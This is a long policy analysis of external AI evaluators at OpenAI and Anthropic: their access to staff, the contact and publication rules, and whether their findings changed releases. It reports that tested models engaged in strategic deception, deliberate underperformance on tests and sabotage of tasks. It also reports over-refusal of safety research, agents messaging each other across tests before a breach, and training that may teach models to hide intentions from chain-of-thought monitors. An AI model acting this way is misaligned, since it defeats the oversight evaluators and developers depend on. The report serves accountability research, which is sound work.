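The lack of an explanation may matter more to the remaining staff than the true reason. Even an employee who thinks OpenAI was probably right can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. The easiest response is to answer only the question asked or pass it to the legal department. Even without a ban, evaluators would then lose the unprompted remarks that help them decide where to look.

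The letter describes its writers' former colleagues as already afraid to speak. This evidence comes from people with close ties to the team, but they had left, and nobody has measured how much less employees now tell evaluators. OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors six weeks after the dismissals, so the worst fear about METR hasn't come true. The terms of that programme give some support to the fear about narrower access, although OpenAI may have planned those terms before it dismissed anyone.

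### Altman's promise and the November programme

On 12 September, Altman called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea". NPR and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) both treat this as a commitment to provide that access. An employee can usually approach a colleague, ask an open question and be sent to someone who knows more. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November gives assessors less freedom than that.

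OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies their behaviour. Each has its own task:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people inside OpenAI for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
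| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, with a further test of the monitoring system provisionally agreed | Saved versions of the model, plus records of its training, testing and monitoring during that run |
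| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating to get a high score | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, plus selected tests and many transcripts |

The access to unreleased models and raw reasoning goes well beyond an ordinary pre-deployment test, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run. But Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, and that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

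Apollo Research's terms show most clearly how contact with staff will work. Apollo can talk to certain employees whom OpenAI approves in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

That process is workable when an assessor needs the engineer who built a particular monitor. It is much less suitable when an engineer wants to report that the approved contacts have described the monitor wrongly. Apollo would presumably hear the engineer's account only after OpenAI knew that the engineer had approached Apollo. After the October dismissals, few people would be comfortable with that, and those with the most awkward information would probably be the least willing to try.

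According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Approved contacts therefore matter more, because assessors can't find disagreements by reading old discussions. A company has good reasons to keep messages about personal matters, legal advice and unrelated products private, but it could still let assessors search the channels about the system they are examining.

Apollo also can't publish information based on its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an approved researcher tells Apollo that a monitor missed a week of agent activity. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

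This rule has some merit, because one person's recollection can be wrong and a formal statement from OpenAI is harder for executives to disown. It also means the employee doesn't have to be the public source. But safety staff most need someone else to raise their concerns when those concerns are about a colleague's judgement or pressure from a manager. The rule works badly in these cases, because no record may exist and OpenAI has little reason to attest to an employee's opinion.

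The assessors can disclose much about these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work essential to the pilot. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to similar redactions, but can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is significant because those models may be OpenAI's most capable.

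OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that this was one of seven principles the company published for outside assessors in September. The delay is clearly sensible for a security weakness. But if a finding is about how managers treated a warning, there may be nothing to fix, and delay would mostly reduce the pressure on those managers.

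Transluce negotiated the best term for safety staff. It will send its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and can raise concerns with the committee directly if executives don't resolve them. If a researcher points Transluce to a bad test and Transluce confirms the problem, directors will read about it even if the researcher's manager doesn't want them to.

OpenAI has told its critics that this is only a first phase. Its spokesperson told NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who now leads the company's frontier assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader access, but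 they haven't settled the details.

This is a reasonable defence of short projects and narrow subjects, since both sides have to learn how to handle the information. It is a weaker defence of the contact rules, because OpenAI can, without waiting for an industry standard, tell its employees that they may approach an assessor about the system under review. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and says the company voluntarily chose credible partners. But he thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, and notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning that promise. A company can comply with the accord while giving evaluators far less access than an employee has.

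### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic, by contrast, says it encourages its staff to share information with six METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian report on Anthropic's announcement). The six have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

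Anthropic had said something similar a month earlier, when it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also evaluate its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and "speak directly to employees". It also acknowledges, as OpenAI does, that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic still chose to start with openness, so the lack of standards doesn't by itself explain OpenAI's more restrictive rules.

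This default should help an Anthropic employee who wants to tell METR about a problem. The employee can cite the company's public encouragement and doesn't have to explain to a manager why the conversation is necessary. At OpenAI, someone who isn't an approved contact has to get permission first, and asking may reveal that they have something critical to say.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in defined categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The categories are supposed to be narrow, but redactions can still remove a lot, as they did in METR's November report on AI-accelerated research at Anthropic.

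The arrangement is also less than two months old, so there is little evidence about how these terms work in practice. Anthropic's encouragement doesn't cover what would happen if employees shared something they shouldn't have. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. That is too sweeping, since METR can still find problems and persuade people. But the objection applies to the contact rules, because Anthropic could withdraw its encouragement just when staff had the most to report.

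### Rules that would protect staff and secrets

A company could greatly reduce the uncertainty by giving employees written permission to share information with evaluators. Before an assessment starts, it could list the systems under review, the kinds of information employees may discuss, and the few kinds that need separate approval. An employee who discussed a listed subject in good faith would be protected even if a manager later regretted it. The permission would have to cover conversations as well as documents, because evaluators often need to hear one answer before they can ask the next useful question.

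If Korbak had received such an authorisation, he and OpenAI could have checked his communication with METR against it. They might still have disagreed about a particular message, but he would at least have known which rule he had allegedly broken. OpenAI says its policies were clear, so it may already have had such a document. If so, it could describe the relevant rule without revealing the information involved.

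Written authority might have helped Balesni more, because his work involved several companies and his duties were probably harder to define. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing materials, which suggests he made at least some of these decisions himself. A colleague from legal or security could have approved the materials instead, provided this took a day or two rather than a month. The rule would not have helped Wang, whose stated offence concerned email.

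Employees also need a protected way to reach an evaluator without first telling their manager or the team being evaluated. The evaluator could check whether the concern fell within the assessment and ask a small group of company lawyers about any information it wasn't sure it could keep. Those lawyers wouldn't give the employee's name to the managers involved. OpenAI's Integrity Line already accepts anonymous concerns, so the company could let staff mark a report for an evaluator and extend its ban on retaliation to cover these reports.

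This probably wouldn't have protected Korbak, because everyone involved knew he was talking to METR. It might have helped Balesni if he had raised a concern through the channel, but not if OpenAI's complaint was about his ordinary work with outside organisations. It would matter most to people who weren't part of the dispute and have since become more cautious. Someone could also use the channel to leak company secrets, so the ban on retaliation shouldn't cover anyone who knowingly sends unrelated trade secrets.

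OpenAI had a named contact in Korbak. His role gave METR someone who understood the technical questions, but it left him personally exposed when the company objected to the communication. Appointing two people would be safer, one from the safety team and one from legal or security, with both seeing the important exchanges. They could settle doubtful cases before anything left the company, and the safety researcher wouldn't have to carry the whole risk. But the second person shouldn't be able to block a request indefinitely, because that would let the company filter what reaches the evaluators.

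Evaluators should also have the right to know when the company removes their contact, and to ask the board committee whether the assessment can continue properly. METR published its Hugging Face report about a month before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, so losing him probably didn't damage that report. Losing a contact in the middle of a four-month assessment could do serious damage, because a replacement might need weeks to learn which records the evaluators had requested.

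Finally, before the company dismisses anyone who deals with evaluators, it should give them its reasons in writing, including the rule and the conduct in question, and let them reply. A board committee or an outside lawyer would then compare both accounts with the evidence. Personal and confidential details could stay private. An urgent security risk might justify suspending someone's access immediately, but the company could still wait for the review before dismissing them.

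This safeguard would have helped in all three cases. A reviewer could have read Korbak's messages to METR, compared the materials Balesni shared with the originals, and looked for Wang's request to the IT department and when she reported opening the email. If the evidence supported OpenAI, the company could have told its remaining staff that someone independent had checked it. If it didn't, the three might have kept their jobs. A company can still write down a false reason, but a specific one is easier to disprove than a general claim of lost trust.

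## Turning findings into changes before release

Good access and frank conversations with employees give an evaluator something worth reporting. The company then has to decide which findings matter and get people to address them before the launch. It can also follow much of the advice and still release the model as planned, as seems to have happened with METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's tests on the gpt-oss models, an unusually well-documented case.

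### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain them, so OpenAI can't recall them or add safeguards later. Before the release, OpenAI simulated an attacker by retraining the larger model to obey dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. If even that version stayed below the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could argue that real attackers probably wouldn't reach it either.

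This argument depends on the strength of the simulated attack, since a half-hearted attempt would make almost any model look safe. OpenAI therefore asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of the research paper and details of the training data, and could question the paper's authors for an hour. They also received transcripts from a rehearsal on an older OpenAI model, o4-mini.

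The reviewers commented on the rehearsal, early enough that OpenAI could still change the experiments on gpt-oss itself. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. These went to both the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the CEO on releases, so the group didn't have to rely on the researchers to pass them on.

OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned extra tests or better ways to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out by OpenAI in 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited ideas for safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI did not ask it whether a group with more resources than the imagined attacker could make the model dangerous. Under these terms, METR could say that a test was weak,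 but a proposal to spend three months on a better one would have been out of scope.

### How much OpenAI adopted

METR later checked OpenAI's published paper against its recommendations:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | Others adopted | All adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Extra tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None proposed | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
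| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, one more than METR counts. The extra one is probably METR's urgent request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed.

OpenAI's totals for all the reviewers show a similar pattern. It acted on nine of the 12 urgent recommendations and two of the other ten, or 11 of 22 overall. These totals don't fit METR's figures, however. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, which would leave the other reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI presumably merged or relabelled some recommendations.

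The gap between urgent and other items is large, but it doesn't prove that calling something urgent makes a company act. METR may have labeled as urgent the problems that OpenAI's researchers also thought most serious, and some of the other suggestions may have taken too long to carry out. Still, if an evaluator sends 17 suggestions without ranking them, the company can choose to act on only the eight easiest.

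### Better evidence for the same decision

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so METR thought the score on this test could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High.

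OpenAI improved its testing in three ways. It reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the earlier version had overstated their performance. It trained its attack version on laboratory procedures containing deliberate mistakes, to prepare it better for the test. It also added a test based on 52 unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves, which the model was unlikely to have seen.

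The attack version still scored below the experts on both tests. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached High, and OpenAI released the models. OpenAI says the reviewers' advice strengthened its evaluation and made its paper clearer, but doesn't say that it changed the decision. A better test could have stopped the release if the model had done well on it. Because the model did badly, the advice strengthened leaders' case for going ahead, which was useful but gave the safety team no leverage.

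Two recommendations that OpenAI didn't fully accept might have affected the decision more directly. One was METR's request for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process covering test results, threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but didn't share them. If safety staff can point to a threshold that leaders accepted in advance, it is hard for those leaders to dismiss an outside test result that exceeds it. They can dismiss the same result much more easily when the decision rests on a holistic judgement.

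The other was a reviewer's proposal to stop using ProtocolQA in deciding whether a model was High, because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying the test gave a safety signal that nothing else did and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. ProtocolQA therefore remained one of the tests on which OpenAI's case for release most depended. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge about making biological weapons, by contrast, every model had beaten four-fifths of the PhD-level experts. OpenAI may well have been right, and dropping ProtocolQA might not have changed anything, because the model also fell short on the new test.

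SecureBio also tested the model itself and found that the attack version generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek's R1, which it took to be the most capable open model then available. This suggested that the release might give the public access to more dangerous biological knowledge. OpenAI made further comparisons and found that two newer Chinese models, released during the work, had roughly caught up. It concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. This was a proper answer to the finding, but it also shows that a competitor's release can quickly weaken an outside evaluator's warning.

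### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show more of the argument between evaluator and company. METR classifies its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection is serious enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR made no critical objections in these three reviews.

| METR's review | Model and launch | METR's main objection | What Anthropic revised |
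|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The model might have bad aims without writing them down in its reasoning | Sections affected by new evidence about how it had trained the model |
| 12 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The model might recognise tests, and little evidence showed the limits of its abilities | Its argument that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals |
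| 8 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A staff survey couldn't show that the model was unable to automate research | METR expected it to correct its summary of the survey |

In the 2025 review, METR asked whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them, which would make monitors that read its reasoning less useful. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

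An earlier draft of METR's review contained six significant and 17 minor objections, and the final version had three and nine. Some of those twelve were new, so more than eleven of the original 23 had been dropped. The question about training pressure probably produced the most valuable result, because Anthropic discovered that the first answer was wrong only after an outsider asked for the evidence behind it. Anthropic also suggested steps to avoid such pressure in future models, and METR called them promising, but Opus 4 had already been on sale for about five months.

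The March review concerned sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promised to publish its report "shortly after the launch", so METR could not have reviewed the final version before the launch. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, although they might also come from other stages of training. After reviewing the revised report, METR dropped this objection and fully accepted the claim. That was the only one of 15 ratings to change. METR was still unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests.

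Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments, on whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task, had methodological problems that had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This slightly reduced METR's worry about that result, but also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

The May review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was harsher. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees, and the review explains why this wasn't enough. The most reassuring answer available was that replacement within three months was less than 50% likely, so someone who thought the chance was 40% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five employees initially chose a different answer, and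 Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers. METR thought this could make people understate the risk, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard.

METR also argued that AI could be dangerous before it replaced researchers completely, because progress could become much faster even if humans still chose the direction of research and AI did everything else. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research before its next report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. METR's criticism may have contributed, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

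All three reviews agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, so they gave safety staff no outside warning to take to the company's leaders. But the last two agreed partly because the model was already in use. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't been public for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the original report.

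A reviewer should use all the available evidence, including evidence that emerged after launch. But Anthropic's leaders could not have had that later evidence on launch day, so a late review can make a release look better supported than it was. If METR had read the same report a week before the launch and refused to endorse its conclusion, safety staff could have cited METR when asking for a delay. That would have tested whether external review gives them leverage.

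### The November assessment and what followed

In its next project at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a question the survey had handled badly, and this time it had much better evidence. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

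METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

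A doubling matters because it is one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private text that METR read, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

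Anthropic's own staff had therefore come close to METR's answer months earlier. Neither group had hard proof. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to weigh it. METR's main contribution was to state publicly, from outside the company, that the figure was about two.

Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. In the first week of November, it wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

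METR may not deserve the credit for this, because Anthropic had to check METR's text for redactions and so probably already knew its conclusions when it wrote the milder version. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose bad news. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, needed little convincing, since he had named AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern in September, when he called on the industry to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, was not surprised by METR's results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a system card six weeks earlier.

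The pause that Amodei announced on 30 November came less than four weeks after METR's assessment. METR's figures may have helped people inside Anthropic who wanted a pause. But the person they needed to persuade already shared their worry, and the company's own estimate was nearly the same as METR's, so this is weak evidence that external evaluators give internal safety teams leverage.

### Looking for a release that changed

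The most promising example comes from Apollo Research, which tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Anthropic's system card shows that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even for internal use, and Anthropic released a later one.

Apollo objected to releasing an early version before launch, as safety staff would hope an outside evaluator would, but the objection may not have changed Anthropic's plans. Companies train many early versions that they never intend to sell, and Anthropic may not have planned to release this one. Anthropic had also seen what METR calls a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions and taken steps against it. If Anthropic's staff had already found the problem and leaders had agreed to fix it, Apollo only confirmed the company's decision.

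Apollo Research's later work gives less reason for optimism. *A Science of Scheming* lists findings from 16 sets of tests since August 2024, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some were worrying. In September 2025, Apollo found evidence that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately did badly on tests. In February 2026, it found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models and outperformed the human baselines. The list doesn't include what the companies did about the findings.

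Apollo's entry for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same day in February, states only that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". Anthropic released the model anyway. An evaluator can decline for many reasons, including a lack of time. But if leaders don't have to respond when an evaluator can't reach a conclusion, an inconclusive test won't delay a launch any more than a test that finds no problems.

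A more modest example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.6 refused much less. METR complained that Anthropic hadn't explained the improvement, then withdrew the complaint after hearing the explanation in private. The institute may well have prompted the change, but executives would need little persuading to make a model more helpful to researchers, so the example is weak evidence of leverage. OpenAI's statement that its work with the British and American institutes led to concrete improvements has the same weakness.

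Leaving aside OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, none of these cases clearly shows an outside test delaying a release that leaders wanted, or forcing them to add a safeguard they had resisted. Such cases may still exist, since improved tests and reports are much easier to see in the public record than changed minds. A company has little reason to announce that it nearly released something dangerous, and employees who won the argument may not be free to talk about it.

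### Findings that arrive too late

OpenAI's release of o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 is the usual example of rushed testing. METR said it had tested the models in a relatively short time. Apollo found that both were less inclined to scheme than the earlier o1, but would still sabotage tasks or deliberately underperform when this served their goals. With the launch so close, a finding like that could go into the system card, but there was little time to retrain the model or check whether a fix had worked.

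Short tests are still common before launches. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Apollo tested near-final versions of several recent OpenAI models. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but any serious repair at that stage means delaying the launch.

Evaluators now get much more time when their work isn't tied to a launch. METR's study of AI agents inside four companies covered a month, its research assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and Apollo is due to spend four months inside OpenAI. With this much time, evaluators can find problems that a ten-day test would miss, and staff can raise them before anyone has promised customers a release date. But because no release depends on the findings, managers can keep putting off their response.

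METR's reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report have a similar weakness. The report described the models as they stood in mid-July. Jurkovic and colleagues published a fairly light review of one section in late October, based on the report alone. METR published its review of the automated-research section on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covered. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, it now makes more than seven months' progress at the old rate in four months. A review this late would have been slightly out of date in 2024, but now the company may already have replaced the model it describes.

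Safety staff can use even a late review of one model to demand better evidence for the next, provided that someone has kept a list of what the company promised. In May, METR told Anthropic to use a larger survey with more precise answers and to report better early signs of acceleration. By August, Anthropic had a numerical estimate of its acceleration, though it had already been tracking some of those signs before METR's advice.

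### Following a finding until someone acts on it

A company can reduce these failures by keeping a short record for every finding that might change a release. METR's request for clear criteria shows how this could work. OpenAI had no such record that is publicly known, so the entries below are only an illustration:

| Entry | What it could have contained |
|---|---|
| Finding | OpenAI has not stated which test results would make a model High |
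| Decision affected | Whether gpt-oss counts as High, and so whether OpenAI can release it |
| Owner | The head of the team running the biology tests |
| Deadline | Two days before the Safety Advisory Group considers the release |
| Written response | The thresholds, or the reason for not giving them to METR |
| Recheck | METR compares the thresholds with the final scores |
| If the deadline passes | The CEO delays the release or accepts the gap in writing |

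The evaluator should fill in the first two entries, because a company may describe a finding so mildly that nobody feels obliged to act. METR's three grades are a good way to decide which findings need a record. A critical objection always needs one, and so does a significant objection if more evidence could make it critical. Keeping a record for each of the 17 gpt-oss recommendations would have made the one about thresholds hard to spot among requests for extra graphs.

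The owner of a finding has to be able to assign people and computing time to it. The safety researcher who arranged the test often can't, and giving them the job lets everyone else ignore the problem. The deadline should be tied to the release decision rather than a fixed number of days. If the launch is moved a week earlier, the deadline should move too, and managers should have to say which checks they are dropping.

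The written response can be a refusal. OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations, and at least one of those reasons was good. A written refusal lets the evaluator reply and the Safety Advisory Group compare the two positions. It also gives safety staff something specific to challenge, which is much easier than arguing with a manager who agrees the issue is important but does nothing.

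Someone other than the owner should then check the fix. METR did this for gpt-oss by reading the published paper, and counted eight adopted recommendations where OpenAI had counted nine. But METR published the results in October, eleven weeks after the release, and OpenAI had it remove a comparison with the earlier draft. A check before the advisory group met would have been more useful, even if METR had only one day to read the new results.

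Before the evaluator reports, safety staff should also write a dated note of what they have asked leaders to do and how leaders answered. If leaders refuse a two-week delay on Monday and agree to it on Thursday after reading METR's report, the note shows that the report probably changed their decision. It also shows whether leaders had agreed before the report, so that nobody credits METR with a decision the staff won on their own.

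## When leaders overrule, reorganise or bypass the safety team

Sometimes the note will record a refusal that leaders don't reverse, whatever an outside report finds. Whether a test could have helped depends on why they refused. They may not have believed the finding, or they may have believed it but decided a launch date or a competitor mattered more. Or the people who could have explained the finding and pressed for a response may already have left or moved to other work. Companies rarely explain their refusals, so sorting real cases this way takes some guesswork, and several cases fit more than one description.

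### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". An outside test would have done little for him, because the dispute was over how to divide the company's resources. OpenAI's leaders had already publicly acknowledged the danger when they set up the team the year before.

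That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI had said at the launch that more than 70 outside experts in fields such as bias and misinformation had also tested the model, but their involvement evidently didn't get its own testers more time.

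Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company closed his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well OpenAI and the world were preparing for very capable AI. He thought neither was ready, but he left mainly because he wanted to publish more freely and work independently, and he didn't describe leaders rejecting a warning. He later became the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

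### The Preparedness team

OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety staff in 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February that the company had moved the team's seven members elsewhere. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August. In July, OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left.

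The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relays the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run the team, now studies the implications of AI that improves itself.

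OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. OpenAI and the newspaper describe much the same arrangement and disagree mainly about whether it is still a team.

Critics worry that a dispersed group is easier to overrule. When one team assesses every severe risk, it can notice that a model is slightly worrying in several areas, and everyone knows who was responsible for warning about it. A biology lead who works among people trying to ship a product may find it harder to object. The changes also fit a pattern. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. In Ali and colleagues' study, frequent reorganisations had broken up the relationships that ethics workers relied on.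 Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of products, much as he had said in 2024.

The argument for dispersing a safety team is that engineers can send warnings to a central team and then forget about them. Specialists who work beside the engineers learn of training changes sooner and can get problems fixed without writing to another department. TNW notes that many security organisations have moved in this direction for the same reason.

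The Hugging Face breach offers some evidence on both sides. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but nobody ran them on the evaluations that led to the breach. A safety specialist working with the people who ran those evaluations might have insisted on using the monitors. But people close to the systems did notice warning signs and underestimated them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that in May one OpenAI team saw agents from separate tests exchanging messages but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

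Dispersal probably does less harm if the leads actually report to Jain and can take a concern to her without going through a product manager. If the managers of their host teams set their priorities and decide their promotions, the critics are right. Outside evaluators had no evident influence on the dispersal. METR and Redwood were investigating the breach at OpenAI that summer, but none of their seven questions covered how the company organised its safety staff.

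### Who slowed Astra down?

OpenAI slowed work on Astra within days of the reported reorganisation. The slowdown is the best evidence that its internal process could still hold a model back.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Who or what was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | The breach, which Hugging Face disclosed before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible |
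| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Internal evaluations and unnamed "expert assessments" |
| 18 August | Disclosed the training pause and kept its largest planned run on hold | Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended the decision |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New internal safety and security requirements |
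| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | Benchmarks and tests by experts |
| 3 September | Released Astra | The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and a decision by OpenAI's leaders |

OpenAI's own staff seem to have made the finding. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments. Some of those experts may have been outsiders, but the announcement described testing by government agencies and AI safety organisations as still to come. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House about the delay voluntarily.

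OpenAI hasn't said who decided on the slowdown. Under the Preparedness Framework it should have been Altman or someone he designated, and Altman defended the slowdown in public. The framework already required safeguards for a Critical model, so staff only had to show that Astra might be one. Whoever made the decision would have had to break the company's published policy to carry on as before.

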